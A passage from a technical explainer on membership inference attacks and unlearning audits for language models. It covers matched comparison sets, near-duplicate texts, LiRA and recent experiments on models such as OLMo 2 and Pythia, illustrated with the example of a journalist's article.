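They then choose members to match these non-members, to compensate for a filter applied to only one of the two sets. A search program starts from a random selection of training texts and repeatedly swaps texts in and out to try to minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets' token frequencies, which is 0 if every token is equally frequent in both sets and 1 if the sets have no tokens in common. Where dates are available, the program also matches their average and spread. The two sets must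 contain the same number of texts and almost the same number of tokens. For academic papers, the average dates of members and non-members ended up one day apart.

Finally, a bag-of-words classifier tried to separate the sets without using the model. Its AUC averaged 0.50 and was between 0.48 and 0.52 for every kind of text.

On this benchmark, Shi, Xiang and colleagues tested 18 attacks against models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The zlib-normalised score, which dates from 2020, and a recent attack that learns from labelled examples tied for the best average AUC, 0.68. When the recent attack had to learn from kinds of text other than the one being tested, its AUC fell to 0.61. The 15 attacks that need no labels averaged 0.58.

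Results varied widely around these averages. The better attacks averaged an AUC of 0.88 on a set of school mathematics problems and 0.50 on academic papers. On the mathematics problems, the zlib score reached 0.99 against the largest model. Repetition does not explain the difference, since the web pages in the benchmark occurred more often in the training data than some of the mathematics sets but were much harder to detect. Despite the earlier failures, membership inference can work very well on large models for particular kinds of text, but an auditor cannot assume that a result on one kind carries over to another.

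The blind classifier ignores word order, so it could miss a remaining difference in phrasing between the filtered non-members and the members. The experiments of Duan and colleagues suggest that any such difference would raise the attacks' scores, so the effect of training would be somewhat smaller than 0.68 implies.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues then removed their matching by keeping the non-members and drawing new members at random from the training data. They matched only the number of texts and tokens, and did this for the seven kinds of text where it made a real difference to the vocabulary. Each attack's AUC changed significantly on three to six of the seven, by as much as 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the loss attack's AUC rose by 0.29 while the zlib score's fell by 0.31, with the same models and texts. A mismatch can therefore hide membership as well as imitate it, depending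 on the attack. An auditor cannot treat a score from mismatched sets as an upper limit, or correct it by subtracting a fixed amount.

### False passes and false failures in unlearning audits

An unlearning audit usually tests whether an attack can tell the forget set from a held-out set that the model never trained on. If the attack can't, the developer passes. The forget set might be one newspaper's archive or one author's novels, while the held-out set is often whatever text the developer has available, so the two are unlikely to match in date and source.

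Suppose that a held-out set has an average loss of 2.9 in every model, and consider two forget sets.

| Forget set | Loss in a retrained model | Loss in the unlearned model | Loss on the held-out set | What the audit concludes | What is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine match reports | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.9 | A trace remains | Nothing remains |
| Experimental poems | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.9 | Nothing remains | A trace remains |

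The match reports are easy for any model to predict, so the developer fails the audit even though unlearning was perfect. Unlearning only partly reversed the drop in loss that training caused on the poems, but because poems are hard for any model to predict, their loss now matches that of the held-out texts and the developer passes. This false pass is the more dangerous error, because nobody has a reason to look further.

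The designers of *MUSE*, a widely used unlearning benchmark, allowed for this. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, use Min-K% to separate the forget set from a held-out set, and do the same with a retrained model. They then calculate

(AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

and count a result near zero as good. They mention that the retrained model's AUC can differ from 0.5 when the forget and held-out sets differ. For the benchmark's news articles they avoided the problem by splitting BBC reports at random. In the example of the poems, the retrained model would have an AUC below 0.5 and the unlearned model an AUC of about 0.5, and the difference would expose the trace.

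Most audits can't make the correction because they lack the retrained AUC, since retraining costs too much. The correction also helps little if the sets differ so much that the retrained model already has an AUC of 0.99, because a remaining trace can then make the audited model's AUC at most 0.01 higher.

Palmer's auditor could measure the loss on her article before and after unlearning, without using comparison texts. This controls for the article's difficulty, which is the same for both models, but not for changes that affect all similar texts. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated one official stage of OLMo 2's training with several thousand new documents inserted, and compared the result with the institute's own model. Training on a research paper lowered its loss by about 0.023 per token more than that of a similar paper they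 had left out. But the loss on papers that neither model had trained on also fell, by about 0.042 per token, because the new model had trained on more papers of that type. Similarly, unlearning a newspaper's archive probably raises the loss on everything written in that newspaper's style. If so, a rise in the loss on Palmer's article would not show that the trace of her article in particular had gone.

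### Assembling a comparison set

The best time to choose comparison texts is before training. Before one stage of a model's training, Banaei and colleagues formed 7,814 pairs of documents of the same type, with similar lengths and similar difficulty for the model at that point. They randomly chose one document from each pair to train on and withheld the other. Because the choice was random, any systematic difference in how much the two groups' losses changed had to come from training on the chosen documents. On the main group of documents, which the model trained on once, every attack that didn't use a reference model had an AUC within 0.07 of chance.

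A developer could do the same with a small part of each source it uses and record the coin tosses. It should pair texts within each publisher's or author's collection, since the texts people ask to have deleted will not be a random sample of the training data. For Palmer's article, the ideal comparison is a set of crime reports from the same newspaper and the same months that the developer randomly withheld from training. The developer could also plant randomly generated texts, though these may be easier to detect than real ones.

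If the developer made no such provision, the auditor has to build the comparison set afterwards:

1. Take non-members from the same source and period as the forget set. If they have to be later than the training data, use only texts from close to the cutoff on both sides.
2. Search for them in the training data, if the developer allows it, and discard those that overlap heavily.
3. Match the two sets on length, quality, date and vocabulary. This has to come after the filter, because the filter changes which texts are left. If the forget set is fixed, adjust the non-members to fit it.
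4. Train a blind classifier on some of the texts, test it on the others, and report its AUC next to the attack's. Report the TPR at a low FPR for both as well, in case the sets differ mainly in a few unusual texts.

Sometimes these steps leave no usable comparison texts. Shi, Xiang and colleagues excluded arXiv, a public archive of research papers, because no candidate passed the 13-token filter, and Wikipedia because they could find no non-members from the same source. An auditor in that position should report that no valid comparison was possible.

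The blind AUC also needs a margin of error. With n texts in each set and no real difference between them, its standard error is about 1/√(6n), which is 0.013 for 1,000 texts per set and 0.041 for 100. With 100 texts per set, a blind AUC of 0.57 could easily be luck, and the sets could differ modestly even if the AUC is 0.50. The blind AUC is also only a lower bound on how much the sets differ, as Meeus and colleagues stress, because a more capable classifier might find differences that word counts miss.

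Beating the blind classifier is therefore not enough to show that an attack detects training. Suppose the attack has an AUC of 0.68 and the blind classifier 0.62. The extra 0.06 might come from training, or the language model might be better than a word count at recognising the style of a particular year. If several different blind classifiers all have an AUC of about 0.50 on a large set, the same 0.68 is much better evidence that the model trained on the texts.

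## When a nearly identical text was in the training data

Suppose a news agency bought Palmer's article, and a website ran it with a new headline and a shorter ending. The developer trained the model on the website but not on the local newspaper. The model would still give Palmer's article a low loss, because almost all of its wording was in the training data, and a membership inference attack could wrongly conclude that the article itself was too. Comparing her article with other crime reports that the newspaper published in the same months would not prevent this mistake, because the website did not copy those reports.

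A text that is absent from the training data may still have a near-duplicate there, such as a slightly different version of the same story from another site. Auditors usually set their thresholds as if the data contained no near-duplicates.

Rezaei and Liu (2022) raised the problem for image classifiers in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* by imagining a trial. An auditor shows the judge images that an attack has flagged as members, with evidence that the attack has a very low false positive rate. The accused developer then collects similar images that everyone agrees were not in the training data and asks the judge to run the same attack on them.

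Rezaei and Liu took images that attacks had flagged in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and searched a larger public collection for the closest images of the same class. On one model, an attack's false positive rate was 0.003% on ordinary non-members but roughly 5% on these close matches, about 1,800 times as high. They concluded that attacks can detect which kinds of image a model has memorised but cannot reliably identify the exact image it trained on. Rezaei and Liu argue that auditors should measure the false positive rate on items close to the one in dispute, much as forensic scientists calculate the chance of a coincidental DNA match for the relevant population.

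The neighbours were different photographs, though, and might have scored highly for reasons other than their resemblance to the training images. To find out, researchers need to compare models trained with and without the similar items.

### The four-world audit

In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained such models, mostly on text. They independently varied whether the training data contained the exact text and whether it contained any siblings. This gives four "worlds", shown here with invented losses for Palmer's article.

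| | No sibling in the training data | Sibling in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Article not in the training data | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Article in the training data | 2.2 | 2.1 |

Ordinary membership inference compares the two losses in the left-hand column. The top row shows whether training on a sibling alone affects the article's loss, and the right-hand column shows whether adding the article changes it further. Suppose the auditor sets the threshold at 2.4, because only 1% of models trained on neither text give the article a lower loss. The attack then flags the article in three of the four worlds, including the one in which the model trained only on a sibling.

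The null hypothesis that the model did not train on the article is true in both cells of the top row. Statisticians call such a hypothesis composite, and a test of it keeps to its stated FPR only if it does so in every case that the hypothesis covers. Let P₀₀ be the chance that the attack flags the article when the training data contains neither it nor a sibling, and P₀₁ the chance when the data contains only a sibling. Liu and colleagues state as a proposition that the worst-case FPR is

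max(P₀₀, P₀₁)

and that holding P₀₀ to 1% puts no limit on it, since P₀₁ could be as high as 100%. If a share π of the absent texts have a sibling in the training data, the overall FPR is

(1 − π) · P₀₀ + π · P₀₁

The proof takes the maximum, or the average, over the two cases, so it holds for any attack and any definition of a sibling.

Suppose that 10% of the absent texts have a sibling in the training data, and that the attack flags 1% of absent texts without a sibling and 99.7% of those with one. Out of 1,000 absent texts, it wrongly flags 9 of the 900 without a sibling and nearly all of the 100 with one, so the real FPR is about 10.9%, although the auditor reports 1%. Even if only 1% of the absent texts had a sibling, the real FPR would be about 2%, double the reported rate. This average doesn't apply to a story that the auditor knows many sites have copied, for which the real rate could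 be close to 99.7%.

### Experiments on news and Wikipedia

Liu and colleagues measured the 99.7% rate in an experiment using CC-News, a collection of web news articles. They searched it for 256-token passages with natural siblings, such as agency stories that several sites had edited differently. They chose 200 families of siblings and 100 control passages without siblings, and removed exact copies. They then fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, 128 times. They included the siblings in half of the runs, and in every run they chose at random whether to include each exact passage.

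The main attack was LiRA, which compares a text's score with its scores in reference models that did and did not train on it. It separated members from non-members almost perfectly when the training data contained no nearly identical texts. When the data did contain them, and the threshold was still set for a false positive rate of 1%, LiRA flagged 99.7% of the passages the model had not trained on. It flagged true members about equally often, so a positive result no longer helped show whether the model had trained on that exact passage.

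| Training data | Model | Attack | Stated FPR | FPR with siblings in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-News | Pythia-2.8B | LiRA | 1% | 99.7% |
| CC-News | Pythia-2.8B | Loss | 5% | 88% |
| CC-News, second run | Pythia-2.8B | Min-K% | 5% | 97% |
| CC-News, after removing the closest siblings | Pythia-2.8B | Loss | 5% | 92–99% |
| CC-News, less similar siblings only | Qwen3.5-2B | Loss | 5% | 37% |
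| CC-News, paraphrases as siblings | Pythia-2.8B | Loss | 5% | 10% |
| WikiText-103 | GPT-2 | LiRA | 1% | 81% |

The control passages show that the thresholds were sound. On CC-News, the loss attack flagged only 1.2% of absent controls. For WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Liu and colleagues used 56 passages with natural siblings and 32 controls, and ran 96 fine-tunings of GPT-2. The false positive rate on the 56 passages was 1.4% when their siblings were absent from the training data and 81% when the siblings were present. On the controls, it was 1.9%.

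Developers commonly remove near-copies before training, but the usual methods miss many of them. Liu and colleagues measured the similarity of two passages by dividing the number of five-token sequences that occur in both by the number that occur in either. They removed siblings with a similarity of 0.8 or more and fine-tuned the model again. The loss attack still flagged 92% to 99% of the absent passages whose siblings remained. Replacing one token changes the five sequences that contain it, so about six scattered replacements in a 256-token passage bring its similarity to the original below 0.8.

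Paraphrases had a much weaker effect. When Liu and colleagues replaced the natural siblings with rewritten versions that kept the facts but shared almost no five-token sequences with the original, the FPR was 10%, against a stated 5%. More training can strengthen the effect. After several passes over a different set of news items, GPT-2 models that had trained on paraphrases of an item could be distinguished from models that had not, with an AUC of 0.89.

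Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, also found that memorisation depends mostly on wording. They inserted made-up 100-token passages and altered copies of them into the training data of four models, then calculated how many exact copies would have made the passages equally easy to detect. An altered copy with 10 tokens replaced counted as 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced still counted as 0.13 to 0.19. Choosing replacements that preserved the meaning made little difference.

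Near-copies are also common in training data after developers remove duplicate documents. In one such dataset, SlimPajama, Shilov and colleagues found that a passage with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 that differed in about 10% of their tokens.

The CC-News rates are probably much higher than an auditor would find for a typical text in a large model's original training data. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on a few thousand passages, which leaves a far clearer trace than one pass through a web-scale collection. Where attacks perform close to chance, as Duan and colleagues found for the Pythia models, training on either the article or a single nearly identical text would usually change the score very little, so the auditor would still struggle to tell which one the model was trained on.

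### The exact text's own trace

Training on the exact text leaves a trace even when the model has also trained on its siblings. On CC-News, Liu and colleagues compared models trained on a passage and its siblings with models trained on the siblings alone, and the loss attack had an AUC of 0.75. The AUC was 0.87 without siblings in either group, and 0.90 with siblings in a run where the model memorised more. Each further exposure to a sequence can lower its loss a little more. Even after GPT-2 had trained on eight exact copies of a Wikipedia passage, a ninth was detectable, with an AUC of about 0.87.

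Whether an attack can detect a text when the training data also contained a near-copy depends on what the model was trained to do. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 in two ways on the same news items and paraphrases of them. When they trained it to predict the text, they could detect the exact item with an AUC of 1.00 despite the paraphrases. When they trained it to sort the items into categories, the AUC was 0.53, because the model had already learned from the paraphrases nearly everything it could learn from the exact item. Much of the earlier research was on image and text classifiers, so its results may not carry over to language models.

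To detect the trace of the exact text, an auditor has to train the reference models on its siblings, the nearly identical texts. When Liu and colleagues did this on CC-News, LiRA detected 64% of members at a false positive rate (FPR) of 2%. But they knew every sibling, and a real auditor would probably know only some. In a test with eight siblings in the training data and a stated FPR of 5%, the actual FPR was 70% when the reference models were trained on one sibling, 19% with two and 6% with four.

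The auditor could instead set a threshold strict enough for texts with siblings and apply it to every text. For the loss attack on CC-News, this cut the worst-case FPR from 88% to 5%. But the TPR fell from 99% to 17% for members with siblings and from 34% to zero for members without them.

### Unlearning one copy while its siblings stay

Suppose the developer trained on both Palmer's article and the website's version, and Palmer asks it to delete only the article. In the invented table, a model retrained without the article still gives the article a loss of 2.3. An auditor with a threshold of 2.4 would report that even this model remembers the article. The developer could pass the audit by raising its model's loss on the article to 2.6, but the model would then be less like a retrained one.

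Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) did this kind of retraining in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on web pages, then looked for 50-token sequences whose second half the model reproduced exactly when given the first half. They found about 150,000 such sequences for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the data and retrained from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of them.

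They searched the training data for a small random sample of these surviving sequences and found near-copies of every one. Many of the examples they printed are website templates, such as genealogy pages in which only the surname changes. The 40% also covers only sequences that the first model had memorised, so the share would be far lower for ordinary text. Still, a model's ability to complete a passage does not prove that the developer trained on that exact passage or failed to delete it.

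Classifiers show a similar effect. In an experiment in *Data Duplication* (2025), a model retrained without some of its data classified 72.2% of the deleted examples correctly, compared with 67.8% of the test data, because duplicates of the deleted examples had stayed in the training set. In *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues could reconstruct images resembling the deleted ones from image classifiers retrained from scratch, as long as similar images remained in the data. They also applied eight inexact unlearning methods to language models fine-tuned on questions and answers. The models generally remembered more of an unlearned answer if reworded versions of it had been in the training data.

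Xu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that even retraining can fail to unlearn an example, because some of its influence survives through similar ones. Under the usual definition, retraining cannot fail, since unlearning is judged by comparison with the retrained model. The disagreement is about what the person asking for deletion wants. Retraining without her newspaper's copy is enough if Palmer wants the developer to stop using that copy. But if she wants the model to forget the story, the developer has to delete the website's version as well.

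The auditor should compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. If the forget set contains only the article, the retraining data should still include the nearly identical texts. If the forget set contains those texts as well, the retraining data must leave them all out. Comparing the article's loss with that of unrelated held-out texts is misleading as long as any nearly identical texts remain in the training data.

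Deleting a family that is defined too broadly can remove a great deal of other text. When Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues deleted only exact copies of their memorised sequences, they removed 0.05% of the training data. Deleting all text that shared at least five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences removed 31%. The model retrained on the rest still completed about 1% of the sequences, but these were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

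### Reporting exposure to the family

The same score shift that makes an attack wrong about the exact text is good evidence that the model trained on something in the text's family. On CC-News, Liu and colleagues distinguished models trained only on a passage's siblings from models trained on neither the passage nor its siblings, with an AUC of 0.98. On WikiText-103, a fixed threshold detected 88% of the families, but its false positive rate was 11% instead of the intended 5%, so family-level findings also need careful calibration.

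They recommend that auditors report the attack's error rates in all four worlds. An auditor who cannot rule out siblings in the training data should decline to give a verdict on the exact text, but can still report that the model trained on some version of it. To find out which version, the auditor would need outside evidence, such as the training data itself, a signed list of its contents or access logs.

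For some purposes, it is enough to know whether the developer used any member of the family. Rezaei and Liu give the example of face recognition, where a person may want to know whether a company used any photograph of them. Palmer may similarly care more about whether the model learned her address from any site's copy than about which copy the developer used.

Membership tests can remain vulnerable to tampering even when texts with similar meanings count as members. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under this broader definition, someone who can alter the training data can still make a test give the wrong answer about a chosen text. The attack pushed the accuracy of existing tests well below that of random guessing.

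## Choosing an attack and measuring its power

The loss attack tends to mistake easy texts for members. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this problem on an image classifier. The attack identified membership correctly about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which it ranks as most likely to be members. The easiest images had a very low loss whether or not the classifier had trained on them.

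### Correcting for difficulty

In the example of ten texts, the loss attack wrongly ranked the software licence, with a loss of 2.2, above the list of rare surnames, with a loss of 3.3. Suppose a reference model that trained on neither text gives the licence a loss of 2.2 and the surnames a loss of 3.7. Subtracting the tested model's loss from the reference model's gives 0 for the licence and 0.4 for the surnames, so the surnames now correctly rank above the licence. The zlib-normalised score is a cruder correction of the same kind.

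It takes more than one reference model to measure how much a text's loss varies between training runs and how far training on that text usually lowers it. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 classifiers on random subsets of the same images and found that both quantities differ greatly between images. A drop in loss of 0.2 may be unremarkable for a poem whose loss varies by 0.3 between runs, but striking for a licence whose loss hardly varies.

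### The likelihood ratio attack, step by step

The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, estimates both quantities for each text separately. To test Palmer's article, the auditor would proceed as follows:

1. Train many reference models in the same way as the developer's model, on random samples of similar data. Include the article in half of the samples.
2. Compute the article's loss in every reference model. Suppose it averages 2.2 in the models that trained on the article, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 2.6 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.2.
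3. Fit a bell curve to each group of losses.
4. Compute the article's loss in the developer's model and find the height of each curve at that loss.
5. Divide the height of the "trained" curve by the height of the "not trained" curve, and flag the article if the ratio exceeds a threshold.

| Loss in the developer's model | Height of the "trained" curve | Height of the "not trained" curve | Ratio |
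|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 2.42 | 0.09 | 28 |
| 2.3 | 2.42 | 0.65 | 3.7 |
| 2.5 | 0.04 | 1.76 | 0.03 |

A loss of 2.3 is 3.7 times as likely if the model trained on the article as if it did not. If the two curves are right, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no other test based on this loss alone detects more members at the same FPR. By assuming bell curves, the auditor needs to estimate only four numbers for each text. The auditor can also use the same reference models for every text under test, if each text goes into a random half of the samples.

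These steps require training new models for each new text. Carlini and colleagues also describe an offline version, in which the auditor trains reference models in advance without the disputed texts. The score then measures how unusual the loss would be for a model not trained on the text. A loss of 2.3 is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean of 2.6, and about 7% of such models would have a loss that low. At an FPR of 0.1%, the offline version's TPR was at most 20% lower than the full attack's.

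The auditor can also use the reference models to measure the attack's power before looking at the developer's model. In this example, if the auditor flags losses below 2.13, the attack flags the article in about 24% of the models that trained on it and about 1% of those that didn't. The auditor would therefore miss the article in about three out of four models that trained on it, even with both curves known exactly.

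Carlini and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model for 20 passes over Wikipedia sentences. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA detected 1.4% of members and the loss attack detected 0.1%.

### Strong attacks on thousands of small models

The near-chance results on the Pythia models could mean either that training leaves little trace of a text or that the attacks were too weak to find it. Wang and colleagues could not test a stronger attack on their shuffled data because training the reference models would have taken too much computing power.

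Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models similar to GPT-2, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. They trained each model on a random half of a pool of up to 100 million web texts. In the main experiment, they made one pass through each model's data, with about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio commonly used to get the most out of a fixed amount of computing.

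With 128 reference models, LiRA beat chance at every model size tested but never reached an AUC of 0.7. Its AUC was 0.592 for the smallest model, 0.699 for one with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2% for a 140-million-parameter model. An auditor who can train only a few reference models might do better with RMIA, an attack that also compares the disputed text with a large set of other texts. With four reference models, RMIA had an AUC of 0.643 and LiRA 0.594, but with 64, LiRA had the higher AUC, 0.678 compared with 0.658.

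Repeating texts in training makes them easier to detect. Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model for two passes over half of its data instead of one pass over all of it, which kept the total amount of training the same. The attack's AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. However, the second pass brought no clear improvement at the lowest false-positive rates, which an auditor would want for making confident accusations.

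Verdicts on single texts were also unstable. For many members, the estimated probability of membership averaged close to 50% and typically varied by about 14 percentage points between target models, so a different random seed could reverse the verdict. LiRA was more reliable for the texts it scored highest. Of the top 1,000, 713 were members, though Hayes and colleagues could not extract any of them in a realistic number of attempts.

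They regard these results as an upper limit on how well weaker attacks would do under the same conditions. That is reasonable for attacks that rely on the loss, but an attack that also examined the model's weights might do better. Few auditors could run even LiRA on a large commercial model. If one training run costs $100 million, 128 reference models would cost about $13 billion.

### A coin-flip experiment on OLMo 2

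The largest model in that study was trained on about 20 billion tokens. The OLMo 2 model of similar size was trained on 4 trillion, then on 50 billion more in a "mid-training" stage. Banaei and colleagues repeated this last stage with documents chosen by coin flip from their 7,814 matched pairs. They kept the same starting point and data order, and replaced only 0.135% of the tokens with the new documents.

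Banaei and colleagues call the Allen Institute's own model the exact counterfactual because it shows what the new model would have been like without these documents. They also checked the candidate documents against the training data and replaced 156 that shared a passage of at least 40 words with it. The main results are for 4,832 pairs of research papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts, with each chosen document inserted once.

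Training on a document left a clear trace on average. In 85.4% of pairs, the loss fell further on the inserted document than on its partner. The average difference was 0.022 per token, far too large to be due to chance in the coin flips.

To see how far an attack could exploit this trace, Banaei and colleagues considered four situations:

- The auditor has no reference model.
- The auditor has the published checkpoint, meaning the model as it was before the last stage.
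- The auditor has a model trained with the same recipe on the same data in a different order. The institute had released one.
- The auditor has the exact counterfactual, which no outsider would have in practice.

The attack subtracts the tested model's loss from the reference model's. For attacks without a reference model, the table gives the best of the seven scores tried.

| Reference model | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR, standardised score | TPR, threshold per domain | TPR, both changes |
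|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.566 | 1.6% | – | – | – |
| Published checkpoint | 0.603 | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| Same recipe, different order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 8.1% | 8.2% | 20.2% |
| Exact counterfactual | 0.767 | 3.8% | 8.8% | 16.5% | 31.4% |

The attack had an AUC of 0.767, but at an FPR of 1% it caught fewer than 4% of members, so it flagged a member less than four times as often as a non-member. If the scores of members and non-members followed bell curves of equal width, the same AUC would give a TPR of about 10% at that FPR. The actual TPR was lower partly because the attack used one threshold for every kind of document. Research papers made up 90% of the inserted tokens, and training on them also lowered the loss on similar papers that were left out. Those papers therefore had the highest scores of any non-members, which raised the threshold for Wikipedia pages and forum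 posts too.

With a separate threshold for each domain, the attack detected 52% of Stack Exchange posts, 9% to 13% of Wikipedia pages and about 5% of full research papers. The average was 16.5%. Palmer's auditor should therefore set the threshold using short crime reports, because a threshold set for all the newspaper's articles might be far too strict or too loose for them.

The standardised score divides a document's average difference in loss per token by the standard error of that average. Suppose two documents both have an average difference of 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between tokens. If one has 100 tokens and the other has 10,000, their standard errors are 0.05 and 0.005, so their scores are 1 and 10. The score therefore ranks the longer document as more likely to be a member. Combined with separate thresholds, the standardised score raised the TPR to 31.4%.

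Banaei and colleagues chose the plain difference in loss before the experiment and added the standardised score and the separate thresholds afterwards. Each separate threshold also depends on a few high-scoring non-members. The higher figures are therefore less certain than the 3.8%, but none of these figures is an upper limit on what an attack could achieve. Using Min-K% alongside the counterfactual raised the AUC to 0.816, and nobody tried attacks on the model's internal activations.

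Repetition had a large effect here as well. Some research papers went into the training data several times:

| Copies in the training data | Average extra drop in loss per token | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

The average effect was nearly proportional to the number of copies. The detection rates for repeated papers are rough, because each is based on about 100 pairs and the threshold depends on one or two non-members. Even so, a paper that appeared eight times was much easier to detect than one that appeared once.

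### How the trace fades without unlearning

Banaei and colleagues compared the two models every 1,000 updates during the stage, which lasted roughly 24,000 updates. A document's trace appeared when the model trained on it, then faded as training continued on other data.

| When the document was inserted | Peak effect per token | Share left at the end of the stage | Effect left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
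| First 4,000 updates | 0.084 | 21% | about 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.022 | 82% | about 0.018 |

The 21% is an upper limit because the first measurement came about 500 updates after the insertion on average, when some of the trace had probably already gone. Nobody had tried to unlearn these documents. Averaged over all insertion times, the trace fell to 39% of its peak after 4,000 to 6,000 further updates.

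An unlearning method that includes long training on the retain set could therefore appear to work because of ordinary fading. If a developer reports that unlearning removed 60% of a trace, the auditor should ask how much the same number of updates would have removed without the unlearning step. The comparison has to use the same learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, because larger updates can overwrite more.

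Documents from early in the stage may still be detectable even though their traces fade. The learning rate fell steadily to zero, so early documents left much larger traces to begin with, and by the end early and late documents had about the same effect. Hayes and colleagues, however, found that texts from late in training were somewhat easier to detect in their models. The effect of timing on detectability probably depends on the learning-rate schedule, so a developer cannot assume that a model has forgotten a text just because it trained on the text long ago.

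Developers usually turn a newly trained model into a chat assistant through post-training. Banaei and colleagues put both models through the institute's full post-training recipe, which consists of training on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then on automatically graded tasks. Afterwards, 89% of the average effect remained, so ordinary post-training is not a substitute for unlearning.

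After post-training, the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697. For Stack Exchange posts, which had been the easiest to detect, it fell from 0.962 to 0.745. The traces of individual documents also changed a great deal, with a correlation of only 0.32 between a pair's difference before and after post-training. An auditor who has measured an attack's power on the base model therefore needs to measure it again on the chat model.

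### One text or a collection

An attack that is nearly useless on one text can be powerful on a collection, because random variation between texts averages out. Let d be the average difference between the inserted document and its partner, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across pairs. To detect the effect 80% of the time with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of pairs needed is roughly

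n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / d)²

where 1.645 corresponds to the 5% and 0.842 to the 80%. With the exact counterfactual, d was 0.71, and Banaei and colleagues needed 13 pairs. When they drew random sets of 13 pairs from their data, the test detected training in 81% of them. The model trained in a different order required 14 pairs. The published checkpoint, for which d was just under 0.27, required 87. By the same formula, lowering the risk of a false alarm to 1% would raise the requirement with the exact counterfactual from 13 pairs to about 20.

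A newspaper with an archive of several hundred articles could therefore have a workable test, while Palmer, with one article, has almost none. The newspaper would still need matched articles that the model never trained on, because differences between kinds of text do not average out over many articles. Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 research papers with Stack Exchange posts. The model had trained on neither, but the test identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

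A collection-level test also provides little evidence about any one member of the collection. If unlearning removed every trace of 95% of the archive and left the other 5% untouched, the average effect would fall to a twentieth of its original size. If the variation between pairs stayed the same, the auditor would need nearly 5,000 pairs to detect that effect with 80% power. The archive would probably pass the test even if Palmer's article were in the untouched 5%.

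### Newer attacks

Several attacks published in 2026 have much higher success rates, mostly on models that researchers had fine-tuned on a small set of texts. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) introduced EZ-MIA, which uses only the positions in a text where the model's first choice is not the correct token. Training on the text raises the correct token's probability at these positions, often without making it the first choice, but changes little where the model is already confident of the correct token.

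The attack compares the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning. At each wrongly predicted token, it measures the change in the log-probability of the right token. The score is the sum of the increases divided by the sum of the decreases. If the changes at four such tokens are +0.6, +0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, the score is 0.9/0.3, or 3. A high score suggests that the model trained on the text.

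On GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, EZ-MIA detected 66.3% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier attack. Ilić and colleagues took members and non-members from the same part of the same dataset, so differences in date or source are unlikely to explain the gain.

But the result depends heavily on how the developer fine-tuned the model. On a set of news articles, the TPR for GPT-2 was 82.6% after ordinary fine-tuning but 1.5% after LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. For the larger Llama 2, the rates were 99.0% and 17.6%. More training data also weakened the attack. When Ilić and colleagues increased the fine-tuning set from 10,000 passages to 250,000, the AUC on another model fell from 0.870 to 0.724. They describe models trained on web-scale data as an open challenge.

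A high AUC did not guarantee a useful TPR for EZ-MIA either. On one model fine-tuned on emails from the energy company Enron, the attack had an AUC of 0.886 but detected only 3.3% of members at an FPR of 1%. It can also mistake near-duplicates of training data for members. Liu and colleagues found that, at a stated FPR of 5%, it flagged 63% of news passages that were not in the training data but had near-duplicates there.

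In *JUMP*, Jun and No (2026) attacked diffusion language models, which fill in many masked tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Their attack also depends on having the model from before fine-tuning. Without it, the average AUC on one model fell from 0.902 to 0.609.

The highest scores come from G-Drift, an attack that needs access to the model's weights (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026, *G-Drift MIA*). The attack takes one gradient-ascent step on a question and its answer and measures how far the model's outputs and internal activations shift. A classifier trained on labelled examples then uses measurements from before and after the step to predict membership. The AUC was between 0.90 and 1.00 on three question sets and three models.

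Ranjan and colleagues treat their members and non-members as coming from the same distribution because both have the same format and subjects. But the members were facts they had fine-tuned the model on, while the non-members were either facts from after the model's original training or plausible wrong answers. The model would probably assign lower probabilities to many of these non-members even without fine-tuning. On one set, leaving out everything measured after the gradient step lowered the AUC only from 0.960 to 0.950, so the step seems to have added little. To show that G-Drift detects training, researchers would need to choose at random which correct facts to train on.

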